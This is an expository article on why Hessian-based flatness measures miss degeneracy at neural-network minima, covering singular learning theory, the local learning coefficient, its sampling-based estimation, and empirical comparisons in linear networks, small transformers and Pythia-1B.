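# Why Hessian flatness misses degeneracy: the critique from singular learning theory

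## What is a flat minimum, and why is flatness measured with the Hessian?

A flat minimum is a setting of a neural network's parameters where the training error is low and stays low when the parameters change slightly. Since the 1990s, researchers have linked flat minima to simple networks and to good performance on new data. They usually measure flatness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the error. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, gives a reason to doubt this measurement. At a neural network's minima, the curvature is zero in many directions, so higher-order terms, which the Hessian leaves out, can determine the volume of nearby parameters with low error. Researchers who work with the theory prefer the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly that volume shrinks as the allowed error decreases.

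### Curvature around a minimum

A neural network computes an output from an input using a list w of d adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The loss L(w) measures how badly the network with parameters w fits the data, averaged over examples. Training changes w in small steps to reduce the loss. The loss as a function of w is called the loss landscape, and a minimum w* is a point where no nearby point has a lower loss.

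With one parameter, basic calculus describes the loss near w*. The first derivative is zero there, so for a small step δ the loss rises by about ½L″(w*)δ². With d parameters the second derivative becomes a d × d matrix, the Hessian H, whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of L with respect to w_i and w_j:

L(w* + δ) = L(w*) + ½ δᵀHδ + terms that shrink faster than |δ|²

The Hessian has d perpendicular principal directions, and its eigenvalues h₁, …, h_d are the curvatures along them. A step of length u_i along each direction raises the loss by about ½(h₁u₁² + … + h_d u_d²). At a minimum no h_i is negative. If one of them is zero, the quadratic term contributes nothing in that direction, so any change in the loss there comes from the higher-order terms that the approximation drops.

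A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so people boil it down to one number. Four are common:

- The **largest eigenvalue** gives the steepest direction. Within a distance r of the minimum, the quadratic part of the loss rises by at most ½h_max r².
- The **trace** is the sum of all the curvatures. Random noise of variance σ² on every weight raises the quadratic part by ½σ² times the trace, on average.
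- The **log determinant** is the sum of the logarithms of the curvatures, and it measures volume. The region where the quadratic part stays below ε is an ellipsoid with volume proportional to ε^(d/2)/√(det H).
- The **rank** is the number of non-zero eigenvalues. It counts the curved directions and ignores how steep they are.

### Why flat minima looked simple

The original argument for flat minima is based on how precisely a network's weights must be written down. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made it in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, a forerunner of their better-known 1997 article. At a sharp minimum, a small rounding error ruins the fit, so the weights need many digits, while a few digits are enough at a flat one. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that takes the fewest bits to state, so on this view the flat network is simpler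 and should overfit less.

They made the idea exact with a box around an acceptable w, extended along the weight axes for as long as the training error stays under a fixed tolerance. If the box reaches a distance Δ_i along weight i, the description length of the weights is the sum of the −log Δ_i. Their algorithm minimized the training error plus a multiple of this length. On a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, ten networks trained this way had error rates within 0.25 percentage points of the best possible rate, while ten trained with ordinary backpropagation were 1.10 to 1.37 points above it.

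This first definition describes a region of nearly constant error, and second derivatives were a way to compute it. In that experiment, the method left one hidden unit active and effectively pruned the rest, so many of the remaining weights could change with almost no effect on the output.

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, revived the idea to explain why networks trained on large batches (many examples averaged into each training step) tended to do worse on test data than networks trained on small batches, even when both fitted the training data. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches of a tenth of the training set. Hessian eigenvalues took too much computation, so they searched a small box around each minimum for the highest loss, which tracks the largest eigenvalue if the box is small enough. By this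 measure, the large-batch minima were 9 to 220 times sharper. On a deep convolutional network for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, large batches lowered test accuracy from 63.1% to 57.8%.

The effect had the same direction in all six networks, but larger increases in sharpness did not always come with larger losses of accuracy. A network for handwritten digits became 167 times sharper and lost 0.2 points of accuracy, while a shallow image network became 9 times sharper and lost 3 points. *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) also cites later findings that changing the learning rate can offset the effect of batch size. Keskar and colleagues made another observation that has held up. Even around the sharp minima, the loss rose steeply only within a small subspace, around 5% of the dimensions, and was fairly flat elsewhere.

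*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) separates the hypothesis that grew out of this work into two claims: flat minima generalize better, and gradient descent tends to end up in minima with large volume, which are the flat ones.

Recent work supports the link between flatness and better generalization only under some conditions. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) found that sharpness, corrected for the scale of the weights, correlates with the gap between training and validation accuracy at 0.45 to 0.69 among networks trained with the same optimizer at a fixed learning rate. The trend does not carry over from one optimizer to another, and it disappears under a learning-rate schedule. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) pushed small transformers that had memorized modular arithmetic towards much flatter minima,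 but they continued to memorize. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found that regularization such as weight decay often leads to sharper minima, which can generalize better.

### What curvature contributes to the free energy

Bayesian statistics offers a more careful version of the bit-counting argument, and it shows how much weight curvature deserves. Take L to be the average negative log-likelihood, so that exp(−nL(w)) is the probability that parameters w assign to the n training examples, and give w a prior distribution φ(w). The evidence for a model, or for one region of its parameters, is

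Z = ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw

and the free energy is F = −log Z. A region with lower free energy holds more of the posterior probability. It can get there by containing parameters that fit very well, or by containing a great many that fit nearly as well.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. The Laplace approximation replaces L with its quadratic expansion around w*, which turns the integrand into a bell curve with a known integral. To leading order, as in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023), the part of the evidence due to volume is φ(w*)·√((2π)^d / det H)·n^(−d/2). Taking the negative logarithm and putting back the fit at w* gives

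F ≈ nL(w*) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H + constants

The first term is the misfit, which grows in proportion to the data. The second is a penalty of ½ log n for each of the d parameters. It grows with n because more data determines each parameter more precisely, so a smaller share of the prior volume still fits the data. The first two terms alone give the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing models. The third term is the flatness term. The constants, −(d/2) log 2π − log φ(w*), do not depend on n.

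The flatness term does not depend on n, the number of examples. Doubling every curvature adds ½ log 2, or about 0.35, per parameter. The parameter-count term grows with n, from 4.6 per parameter at ten thousand examples to 6.9 at a million. Similarly, *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum as V(ε) ≈ c·ε^(d/2), where d is the number of parameters and curvature affects only the constant c.

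Flatness can still be used to compare two minima of the same model, because they have the same d and the term (d/2) log n cancels. If they also fit equally well and have the same prior density, only curvature distinguishes them. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) accept this justification of flatness for models where the quadratic expansion holds, but object that neural networks are not such models.

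### One function, many curvatures

An older objection concerns the size of the curvatures, and a network with two weights is enough to show it. Suppose the network f(x) = abx is trained to match y = x on inputs with mean square 1. The squared-error loss is (ab − 1)², which is zero wherever ab = 1. The Hessian there has 2b² and 2a² on the diagonal and 2 off the diagonal. Its determinant is zero, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other equals the trace, 2(a² + b²).

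| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 4 | 200.02 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 4 | 200.02 |
| Determinant | 0 | 0 |
| Rank | 1 | 1 |

Raising b by 0.01 brings the loss to 0.01 at (10, 0.1), but only to 0.0001 at (1, 1). Measured by the trace of the Hessian, the minimum at (10, 0.1) is about fifty times sharper. Yet both networks compute f(x) = x, so they must generalize equally well.

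Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that the same trick works in real architectures with rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the network's function unchanged. This rescaling changes the Hessian from H to DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/α for the first layer and α for the second. At any minimum where H is not zero, a suitable α makes the largest eigenvalue and the trace arbitrarily large. The rescaled network still computes the same function, so it generalizes as well as the original despite being sharper.

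Measuring volume directly has the same problem if the region is unbounded. In the example, the points with loss below ε form an endless band around the curve ab = 1, and the band's area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved that in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, every non-trivial minimum is likewise infinitely flat by this measure. They also pointed out that, more generally, a smooth change of coordinates can alter the shape of the loss landscape without changing the functions its points represent.

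Training may rarely reach the extreme rescaled versions of a network. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled a network and then trained it further, its flatness soon returned to a typical value. Researchers have also designed measures that correct for scale, including the one Čović and colleagues used, although even with that measure, networks trained with different optimizers formed separate clusters. The rescaling objection shows that flatness can't define simplicity, but flatness may still correlate with it.

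Rescaling does not change the Hessian's rank, because D is invertible and multiplying by an invertible matrix preserves rank, so the rank in the table is 1 at both points. Anyone who wants a Hessian measure that does not depend on scale might therefore count the curved directions and ignore how steeply they curve.

### Regular and singular models

Singular learning theory is concerned with zero eigenvalues like the one in the example. Lau and colleagues, following Watanabe, call a model **regular** if different parameters always give different probability distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. They call it **singular** otherwise. The Fisher information matrix averages the products of the first derivatives of the log-likelihood. At parameters that reproduce the true distribution, it equals the Hessian of the expected loss, so a regular model has positive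 curvature in every direction there.

In the model f(x) = cx with noise added to the output, each c gives a different line and the model is regular. Writing c as ab leaves the set of functions unchanged, but the redundant weight makes the model singular, because (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function and the Fisher matrix has determinant zero everywhere.

Real networks have many redundancies of this kind. Each ReLU unit's incoming weights can be scaled up and its outgoing weights scaled down by the same factor without changing the function, so a hidden layer of 1,000 working units has at least 1,000 directions along which the loss is constant. If two units compute the same thing, shifting weight from one unit's output connection to the other's doesn't change the loss. If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value. Swapping two units also leaves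 the function unchanged, but it produces a separate copy of the minimum rather than a flat direction. Murfet and colleagues show that for feedforward ReLU networks, the Hessian of the expected loss is degenerate at every parameter that reproduces the true distribution.

Measured spectra fit this picture. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, report that trained networks usually have a few large outlying eigenvalues and a broad bulk near zero. A shortage of data explains some of the bulk. With a single output, each training example adds at most one to the rank of the main part of the Hessian, so a network with more parameters than examples must have zero eigenvalues there. But Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, points out that the bulk persists when examples far outnumber parameters. Arjevani traces it to nearby,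 highly symmetric configurations, whose symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be exactly zero. Moving away from such a configuration breaks the symmetry and leaves a cluster of eigenvalues near zero. Some eigenvalues in these spectra are small but positive, which makes the rank of a trained network's Hessian hard to determine numerically.

The determinant of H is the product of its eigenvalues, so a single zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity, whatever the other eigenvalues are. The Laplace formula then gives a free energy of minus infinity. But the prior integrates to one, so the free energy around the best-fitting parameters cannot be below nL(w*). The formula fails because its bell curve never falls off along a direction of zero curvature, so the approximation counts an infinite width of equally good parameters.

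One can patch the formula by replacing each zero eigenvalue with a small constant κ. Suppose two networks differ only in a thousand directions, where one has curvature 1 and the other has curvature 0. Their flatness terms then differ by 500 log(1/κ). This difference is about 4,600 for κ = 10⁻⁴ and 6,900 for κ = 10⁻⁶, although neither loss landscape has changed.

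## What does the Hessian miss at a degenerate minimum?

Along a direction of zero curvature, the loss can stay constant or rise as the fourth or eighth power of the distance. The Hessian eigenvalue is zero in every case, but the volume of low-loss parameters differs. Watanabe worked out what this means for Bayesian statistics in a 2001 paper and in the 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. Murfet, Wei and colleagues brought the argument to deep learning. In August 2023 Lau, Murfet and Wei turned it into a measure for a single trained network in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, the first version of the paper by Lau and colleagues. Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023), in the "Against Hessians" section of *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, call the Hessian "a poor judge of volume" and its rank an insufficient notion of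 complexity.

Similar criticism exists outside singular learning theory. *On the geometry of flat minima* (2025) argues that choosing the minimum with the smallest top Hessian eigenvalue "arbitrarily discards higher-order variation". But its own definition of flatness still gives the Hessian priority, because for a smooth function, a flat minimum must be a local minimum of the top eigenvalue among points with the same loss.

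### How fast the volume shrinks

Let V(ε) again be the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum, now counted only inside a small ball around w*. Watanabe extended the quadratic law, V(ε) ≈ c·ε^(d/2), to all analytic losses, meaning losses that equal their own Taylor series near every point:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), known in algebraic geometry as the real log canonical threshold. It is a rational number no larger than d/2, and a lower λ means more volume is left as the tolerance shrinks. The multiplicity m is a positive integer, usually 1, and the logarithm drops out when m = 1.

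Halving a small ε divides the volume by about 2^λ, so specifying the parameters to within the tighter tolerance takes about λ more bits. Lau and colleagues present this as the description length that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber sought, without the dependence on a chosen tolerance.

The same exponent appears in the free energy. In the integral for the evidence, parameters whose excess loss is well below 1/n keep almost all their weight, and those well above 1/n lose almost all of it. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−nL(w*)) times V(1/n), and its negative logarithm is

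F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constants

This is Watanabe's free energy formula, applied to a neighborhood of one minimum. It assumes no nearby minimum is more degenerate than w*. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the formula gives the (d/2) log n term of the Laplace approximation. Otherwise, the coefficient of log n is λ instead of d/2.

λ also survives the rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used against flatness. A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse multiplies small volumes by its Jacobian determinant, and near w* this factor stays between two positive constants. The new V(ε) is then at least a fixed fraction of the old one and at most a fixed multiple of it, so c can change but λ and m cannot. For the network abx trained to match y = x, λ is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the trace of the Hessian differs fiftyfold. The volume at any fixed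 ε has no such invariance.

A change of variables can alter λ if its inverse is not smooth. Substituting w = u³ turns the loss w² into u⁶ and lowers λ from 1/2 to 1/6, even though the two versions can represent exactly the same functions. The inverse here is a cube root, which is not smooth at zero. So λ depends on how an architecture turns weights into functions, but not on the units used to measure the weights.

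To calculate λ by hand, one looks for coordinates u in which the excess loss is a product of powers, u₁^(2k₁)⋯u_d^(2k_d), up to a positive factor. Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that such coordinates exist, possibly in several overlapping patches. The change of coordinates can map several points to one, so its Jacobian determinant can vanish, and this determinant also takes the form u₁^(h₁)⋯u_d^(h_d). Each coordinate with k_j > 0 has a ratio (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The smallest ratio across all patches is λ, and m is the largest number of coordinates in any one patch that attain it.

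### Equal Hessians, unequal volumes

With one parameter, no change of coordinates is needed. The loss w⁴ is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/4), so the low-loss interval has width 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. For w⁸, the width is 2ε^(1/8) and λ = 1/8.

| Loss | Second derivative at 0 | λ | Width at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Width at ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | 1/2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
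| w⁸ | 0 | 1/8 | 0.63 | 0.2 |

The Hessian distinguishes w² from w⁴ and w⁸, but it can't distinguish w⁴ from w⁸. The interval for w⁸ is about three times as wide as the one for w⁴ at the looser tolerance and ten times as wide at the tighter one, and the ratio keeps growing as the tolerance shrinks.

Adding a small constant κ to the zero eigenvalue does not help, because both losses get the same κ. The patched approximation ½κw² then gives both an interval of width 2√(2ε/κ). Tuning κ can fix only a single case. For w⁴, κ = 0.02 gives the correct width of 0.2 at ε = 10⁻⁴, but at ε = 10⁻⁸ it gives 0.002, a tenth of the true width. The patch makes the direction quadratic, so its exponent is 1/2 for any κ.

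The error in the free energy adds up over directions. Suppose two networks differ in a thousand directions, where one network's loss rises like w⁴ and the other's like w⁸. Their λ values then differ by 125, and their free energies by about 125 log n. With a million examples that is about 1,700, whereas the patched Hessian gives a difference of zero.

In Hoogland and van Wingerden's two-parameter example, the losses w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ both have a zero Hessian at the origin, but λ is 1/2 for the sum and 1/4 for the product. Hoogland's earlier post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* calls adding the constant "a dirty, insidious practice", but grants that small eigenvalues are probably a useful proxy for how well a particular network generalizes.

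### When minima cross

The two-weight network f(x) = abx gives a less artificial example of degeneracy than powers of a single weight if the target is zero instead of y = x. With inputs of mean square 1, the loss is (ab)², which is zero on the axes a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. At every other point on either axis, the loss curves upward perpendicular to that axis, so the Hessian has rank 1 and λ = 1/2. At the origin, every second derivative is zero, so the Hessian has rank 0.

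Going by the rank, one would expect a much larger volume at the origin. Within the square where |a| and |b| are at most 1, the area with loss below ε is

V(ε) = 4√ε + 2√ε · (−log ε)

so λ is still 1/2, and the crossing shows up only in the multiplicity, m = 2. The recipe gives the same answer: a²b² is already a product of powers, and both coordinates have the ratio 1/2. For comparison, the loss b² alone, with its single line of minima, has an area of 4√ε in the same square. The crossing makes the area 5.6 times as large at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 10.2 times at 10⁻⁸. That gain grows only logarithmically, and the drop in rank from 1 to 0 leaves the exponent where it was.

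In larger networks, λ can differ by a factor of ten between two minima with the same Hessian. One example is a network with one input, one output and 100 hidden units, without biases, trained on the zero function and with all 200 weights at zero. The output is a sum of terms that each contain at least two weights, and the loss squares it, so the Hessian is the zero matrix whether the hidden units are linear or apply tanh. But λ is 1/2 for the linear network and 5 for the tanh network.

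These values follow from a formula in Kurumadani's *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026). Let a_i and b_i be the output and input weights of unit i. The linear network computes zero whenever it meets the single condition Σa_i b_i = 0. The Taylor series of tanh contains every odd power of x, so the tanh network must also satisfy Σa_i b_i³ = 0, Σa_i b_i⁵ = 0 and so on. The later conditions count for less because high powers of small weights are tiny. Kurumadani compares the calculation to shopping on a budget, which here is 100, one unit for each input weight. A condition of order k, meaning one that contains b_i^k, costs k and adds 1/2 to λ. Since 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 19 = 100, the budget covers ten conditions and λ = 5. In general the formula gives only an upper bound, but for networks with one input it agrees with the known exact values. Exact values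 are known only for linear networks and a few types of three-layer network, and elsewhere λ has to be estimated by sampling.

### A point that outweighs a line

Lau, Murfet and Wei use a third loss to show what degeneracy does to the posterior:

L(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴

The loss is zero on the line w₁ = 1 and at one isolated point, the origin. On the line, the loss is quadratic in w₁ and constant along w₂, so the Hessian has rank 1 and λ = 1/2. Near the origin, the first factor is close to 1 and the loss is about r⁸, where r is the distance from the origin. The region r⁸ < ε is a disc of area πε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The recipe gives the same value here too, because substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv gives the loss a factor u⁸ and the Jacobian a factor u, and (1 + 1)/8 = 1/4.

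The line of perfect solutions can hold more posterior probability than the origin when there is little data, but the origin holds more as n grows. The posterior mass near the line shrinks like n^(−1/2), while the mass near the origin shrinks only like n^(−1/4), so the ratio of the origin's mass to the line's grows like n^(1/4). With a uniform prior over a wide region, the origin holds roughly ten times as much mass as the line at n = 10,000 and a hundred times as much at n = 10⁸. In the limit, the posterior concentrates at the origin.

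Counting the dimensions of the set of minima would give the wrong answer, since the line has one dimension and the point has none. Comparing Hessian ranks happens to give the right answer, the origin, but it does not give the exponent, because half the rank there is 0 while λ is 1/4.

### When counting curved directions is enough

How much the Hessian misses depends on the type of minimum. In a regular model, it determines the volume to leading order, since λ is d/2 and the determinant gives the constant c.

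A minimally singular model has the simplest kind of flat directions. Its minima form a smooth surface, and the loss has positive curvature in every direction perpendicular to that surface. Suitable coordinates turn the loss into a sum of r squares, where r is the Hessian rank, and the other d − r coordinates have no effect. The volume then scales as ε^(r/2), so λ is half the rank. The network abx fitted to y = x is an example, with rank 1 and λ = 1/2 all along the curve ab = 1. Dropping the zero eigenvalues gives the correct exponent in this case, while replacing them with κ would bring it back up to d/2.

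Earlier work on flat minima partly relied on this benign case. Smith and Le (2018), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, acknowledged that the evidence must account for degeneracy, but argued that degeneracy does not seriously limit the Laplace approximation. Lau and colleagues call this "only partially true" because the claim holds for a very benign type of degeneracy but fails in general.

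In the general case, the loss rises more slowly than quadratically along some zero-curvature directions, or several surfaces of minima meet. Neither the size of the Hessian's eigenvalues nor the number that are nonzero then determines λ. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, compare three minima of a two-layer linear network, f(x) = UVx, with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units, 10 outputs and 26 weights. The target is a rank-1 matrix, which all three minima compute exactly.

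| Minimum | Hessian rank | Half the rank | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| U of rank 2, V of rank 1 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| U of rank 1, V of rank 2 | 21 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| U and V both of rank 1 | 12 | 6 | 7 |

Where both matrices have rank 1, the second hidden unit is idle on both sides. Apart from the 12 curved directions, the loss there behaves like |p|²|q|², where p stands for two of the remaining weights and q for nine. The product is small if either factor is, and keeping the two weights in p small removes less volume than keeping the nine in q small. This adds 2/2 = 1 to the 6 that the curved directions contribute to λ. The minimum with the idle unit looks simpler than the one in the first row when judged by Hessian rank, but both have the same λ.

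The table also shows a problem for the LLC, because all three minima compute the same function but λ is 7 at two of them and 10.5 at the other. Rescaling the weights can't change λ, but λ can differ between sets of weights that compute the same function and aren't rescalings of each other. The LLC therefore measures the complexity of a parameter setting within an architecture, not of the function alone.

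### What the rank still reveals

The Hessian rank does put limits on λ. Muta and Imaizumi prove that at any local minimum of an analytic loss

rank/2 ≤ λ

Their proof begins with the splitting lemma, which gives coordinates near the minimum in which the excess loss is |u|² + R(v). Here u has as many components as the Hessian has non-zero eigenvalues, and R is non-negative, with zero second derivatives at the minimum. Deleting R can only lower the loss and so enlarge the low-loss region. The remaining sum of squares has an exponent equal to half the Hessian's rank, so the true exponent must be at least that large.

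Many practical networks use ReLUs, which are not analytic. Muta and Imaizumi compared Hessian spectra with estimates of λ in small networks that computed the zero function. For GELU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU, the number of large eigenvalues stayed roughly below 2λ, but the results did not clearly support this bound for ReLU units.

A limit from above comes from Bushnaq (2024), in *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*:

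λ ≤ rank/2 + (d − rank)/4 = (d + rank)/4

This also follows from the splitting lemma. R has no second-order terms, and it can't begin with a third-order term because that would make the loss negative on one side of the minimum. So R grows no faster than a multiple of |v|⁴, and each zero-curvature direction contributes at most 1/4 to λ. Together, the two bounds mean that each zero eigenvalue lowers λ from the regular value d/2 by between 1/4 and 1/2 on average.

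Bushnaq concludes that the Hessian gives a pretty good idea of λ, especially when few eigenvalues are zero. With a million parameters and a rank of 900,000, λ must lie between 450,000 and 475,000. With a rank of 100,000, it can lie anywhere from 50,000 to 275,000. Trained networks tend to be closer to the low-rank case. Hoogland and van Wingerden note that most of the eigenvalues are often zero. In the tanh network with 200 weights at zero, the bounds allow anything from 0 to 50, and the true value is 5. Higher-order terms can narrow the range. If the fourth-order terms in the zero-curvature directions vanish too, Bushnaq's argument replaces the 4 in (d − rank)/4 with 6. But the arrays of higher derivatives take a lot of computing resources to handle in large networks.

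The first bound says that the rank gives a lower bound on complexity. Hoogland and van Wingerden originally called it an upper bound in a footnote, which they later corrected. An upper bound fails for the network abx at the origin, where the rank is 0 but λ = 1/2. A minimum with a high rank must therefore have a high λ, but if the rank is zero, we know only that λ is at most d/4.

Both λ and the rank can mislead when an eigenvalue is tiny but positive. The loss w⁴ + 0.001w² has rank 1 and λ = 1/2, the same as w². But at ε = 10⁻⁴, its low-loss interval is 0.195 wide, almost the same as the 0.2 for w⁴ and about ten times the 0.02 for w². The quadratic term dominates only when ε falls well below 2 × 10⁻⁶, which in the free energy corresponds to well over 500,000 examples. Until then, the volume shrinks at nearly the rate of a degenerate minimum, although the minimum is regular.

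## Does the local learning coefficient show more than the Hessian in trained networks?

For most networks, researchers compare the Hessian with an estimate of the local learning coefficient λ, written λ̂, which they obtain by sampling weights near the trained ones. In small transformers, λ̂ shows changes during training that the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue do not. Researchers have separated the second-order part of λ̂ from the rest in only one large model, where almost all of λ̂ was second-order as long as the sampled weights preserved the model's predictions.

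### How the estimator works

The method of Lau and colleagues starts at the trained weights w*. A sampler then draws nearby weights w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

The first term favors weights with low loss, and the second pulls the sampler back towards w* with strength γ. The estimate compares the average loss of the samples with the loss at the start:

λ̂ = nβ × (average sampled loss − L(w*)), with β = 1/log n

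For a million examples nβ is about 72,000, so a λ̂ of 100 means that the loss rose by only 0.0014 on average.

The formula works because the loss values of the samples depend on how much volume there is at each loss level. If the volume with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ and we ignore the pull, the density of excess loss among the samples is proportional to ε^(λ−1)·exp(−nβε). This density has mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. For the loss w⁴ the result is 1/4, although the sampler never computes a fourth derivative. The formula uses β = 1/log n because Watanabe proved that the average of nL at this value agrees with the free energy to leading order.

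Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on the loss of a small batch of examples, pulls them towards w*, and adds random noise. A step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training, so the method is practical for large networks.

### A relative of older sharpness measures

Lau and colleagues point out that their estimator resembles sharpness measures inspired by PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of randomly perturbed networks on new data. Such a measure is the average rise in loss when Gaussian noise of variance σ² is added to every weight. For a quadratic loss, this rise is ½σ² times the Hessian trace.

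The difference is that SGLD favors perturbations that keep the loss low, so its samples can spread out along a degenerate valley. On a quadratic loss, one can calculate how much this matters. Let σ² = 1/γ be the variance that the pull alone would allow. A direction with curvature h then contributes

½ · nβσ²h / (1 + nβσ²h)

to λ̂. If nβσ²h is small for every direction, the contributions add up to ½nβσ² times the trace, which is the PAC-Bayes measure multiplied by nβ. If nβσ²h is large, the direction contributes ½ however steep it is, and λ̂ approaches half the Hessian rank. The settings therefore determine whether λ̂ behaves more like a trace or more like a rank.

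A direction where the loss rises as the fourth power contributes 1/4 to λ̂ if the pull toward the trained weights is weak enough. So does a quadratic direction whose curvature equals γ/(nβ). A single value of λ̂ doesn't distinguish the two, so a low estimate is not by itself evidence of higher-order degeneracy.

### Known values in linear networks

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices with no nonlinearity in between. These networks can only compute linear functions, but their loss landscapes are singular, and Miki Aoyagi has derived their exact learning coefficients. The estimates stayed close to the exact values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. They were about as accurate at minima found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) as at known minima of the expected loss.

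This is good evidence that the sampler can recover a coefficient in a very large space. It is weaker evidence for the critique of the Hessian, because half the Hessian rank equals λ at many minima of linear networks, including two of the three in Muta and Imaizumi's example. When no exact value is known, Lau and colleagues compare estimates only between networks that differ in one respect, such as batch size, and don't interpret the absolute numbers.

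### Stages of training in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues compared λ̂ with Hessian statistics during training. They trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on in-context linear regression, where it saw input–output pairs from a random linear function and had to predict the next output. At each checkpoint, they estimated λ̂ from ten SGLD chains of 5,000 steps, discarding the first 1,000 steps of each. They smoothed the curve of λ̂ over training and placed a stage boundary wherever it leveled off, which gave five stages.

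The trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian revealed only one of the four boundaries and sometimes moved in the opposite direction to λ̂. Around step 20,000 the curvature began to fall while λ̂ was still rising, and around step 120,000 the curvature started to rise again after both had been falling. Hoogland and colleagues attribute the difference to the few steep directions that dominate these two statistics.

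The count of three misses out of four is bound to favor λ̂, because λ̂ was used to define the boundaries. But most of the stages also coincided with changes in the model's behavior or internal structure, which suggests that the boundaries reflect more than λ̂ itself. In the second stage, for example, the model learned to use the examples in its context. The pattern of stages also recurred in five training runs with different random seeds. However, two of the four boundaries were already visible in the loss curve, and the exact positions depend on the amount of smoothing and the spacing of checkpoints.

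The comparison also leaves out the Hessian rank, the second-order quantity most closely related to λ. Since λ does not depend on steepness, it could diverge from the trace even in a network whose minima had no higher-order degeneracy.

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, in which the Hessian trace follows λ̂ more closely. The trace shows the transitions from the first stage to the second and from the third to the fourth, but not from the second to the third. After the fourth stage it keeps rising, while λ̂ mostly levels off. Computed for single attention heads, the trace partly separates heads with different roles, though its peaks are harder to locate. The trace of the Fisher information matrix gives a similar but noisier curve.

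Measurements of this model's Hessian rank are inconclusive. Large matrices require approximate methods, and these are sensitive to the threshold below which an eigenvalue counts as zero. There is therefore still no reliable comparison of the local learning coefficient with Hessian rank in a small transformer, which would be the most direct test of the critique in such a model.

### Separating λ̂ from curvature in a billion-parameter model

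A more direct test is to compute λ̂ with both the true loss and its quadratic approximation, and compare the results. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, did this for Pythia-1B, a language model with 154 public training checkpoints. They divided the model into 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 feedforward blocks) and perturbed the weights of one component at a time while the model completed strings of nested brackets.

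They measured how far the perturbed model's predictions moved from those of the trained model, instead of measuring the usual loss. The trained weights are an exact minimum of this measure, and the Hessian there equals the Fisher information matrix. They also defined a region where the predictions stay nearly the same by limiting how much the predicted probabilities, loss and accuracy could change and how far the weights could move.

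Inside this region, λ̂ contained almost nothing beyond second-order information. When nβσ² was 10,000, with σ measured relative to the typical size of a weight, the higher-order terms made up 0.032% of the estimate in the median case and less than 0.33% in nine cases out of ten. When nβσ² was 10, the ranking of the 144 components by λ̂ correlated at 0.997 with their ranking by Fisher trace, as the quadratic formula predicts.

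λ̂ still differs from the trace when nβσ² is large, because steep directions then contribute no more than ½ each. In the final model, the estimate is 28% of its trace-based value at nβσ² = 10,000 and 4% at a million. By then it is roughly a count of curved directions. The count has no natural stopping point: between 10,000 and a million it grows about fourfold for every tenfold increase in nβσ², because there is no gap in the spectrum between large and small eigenvalues.

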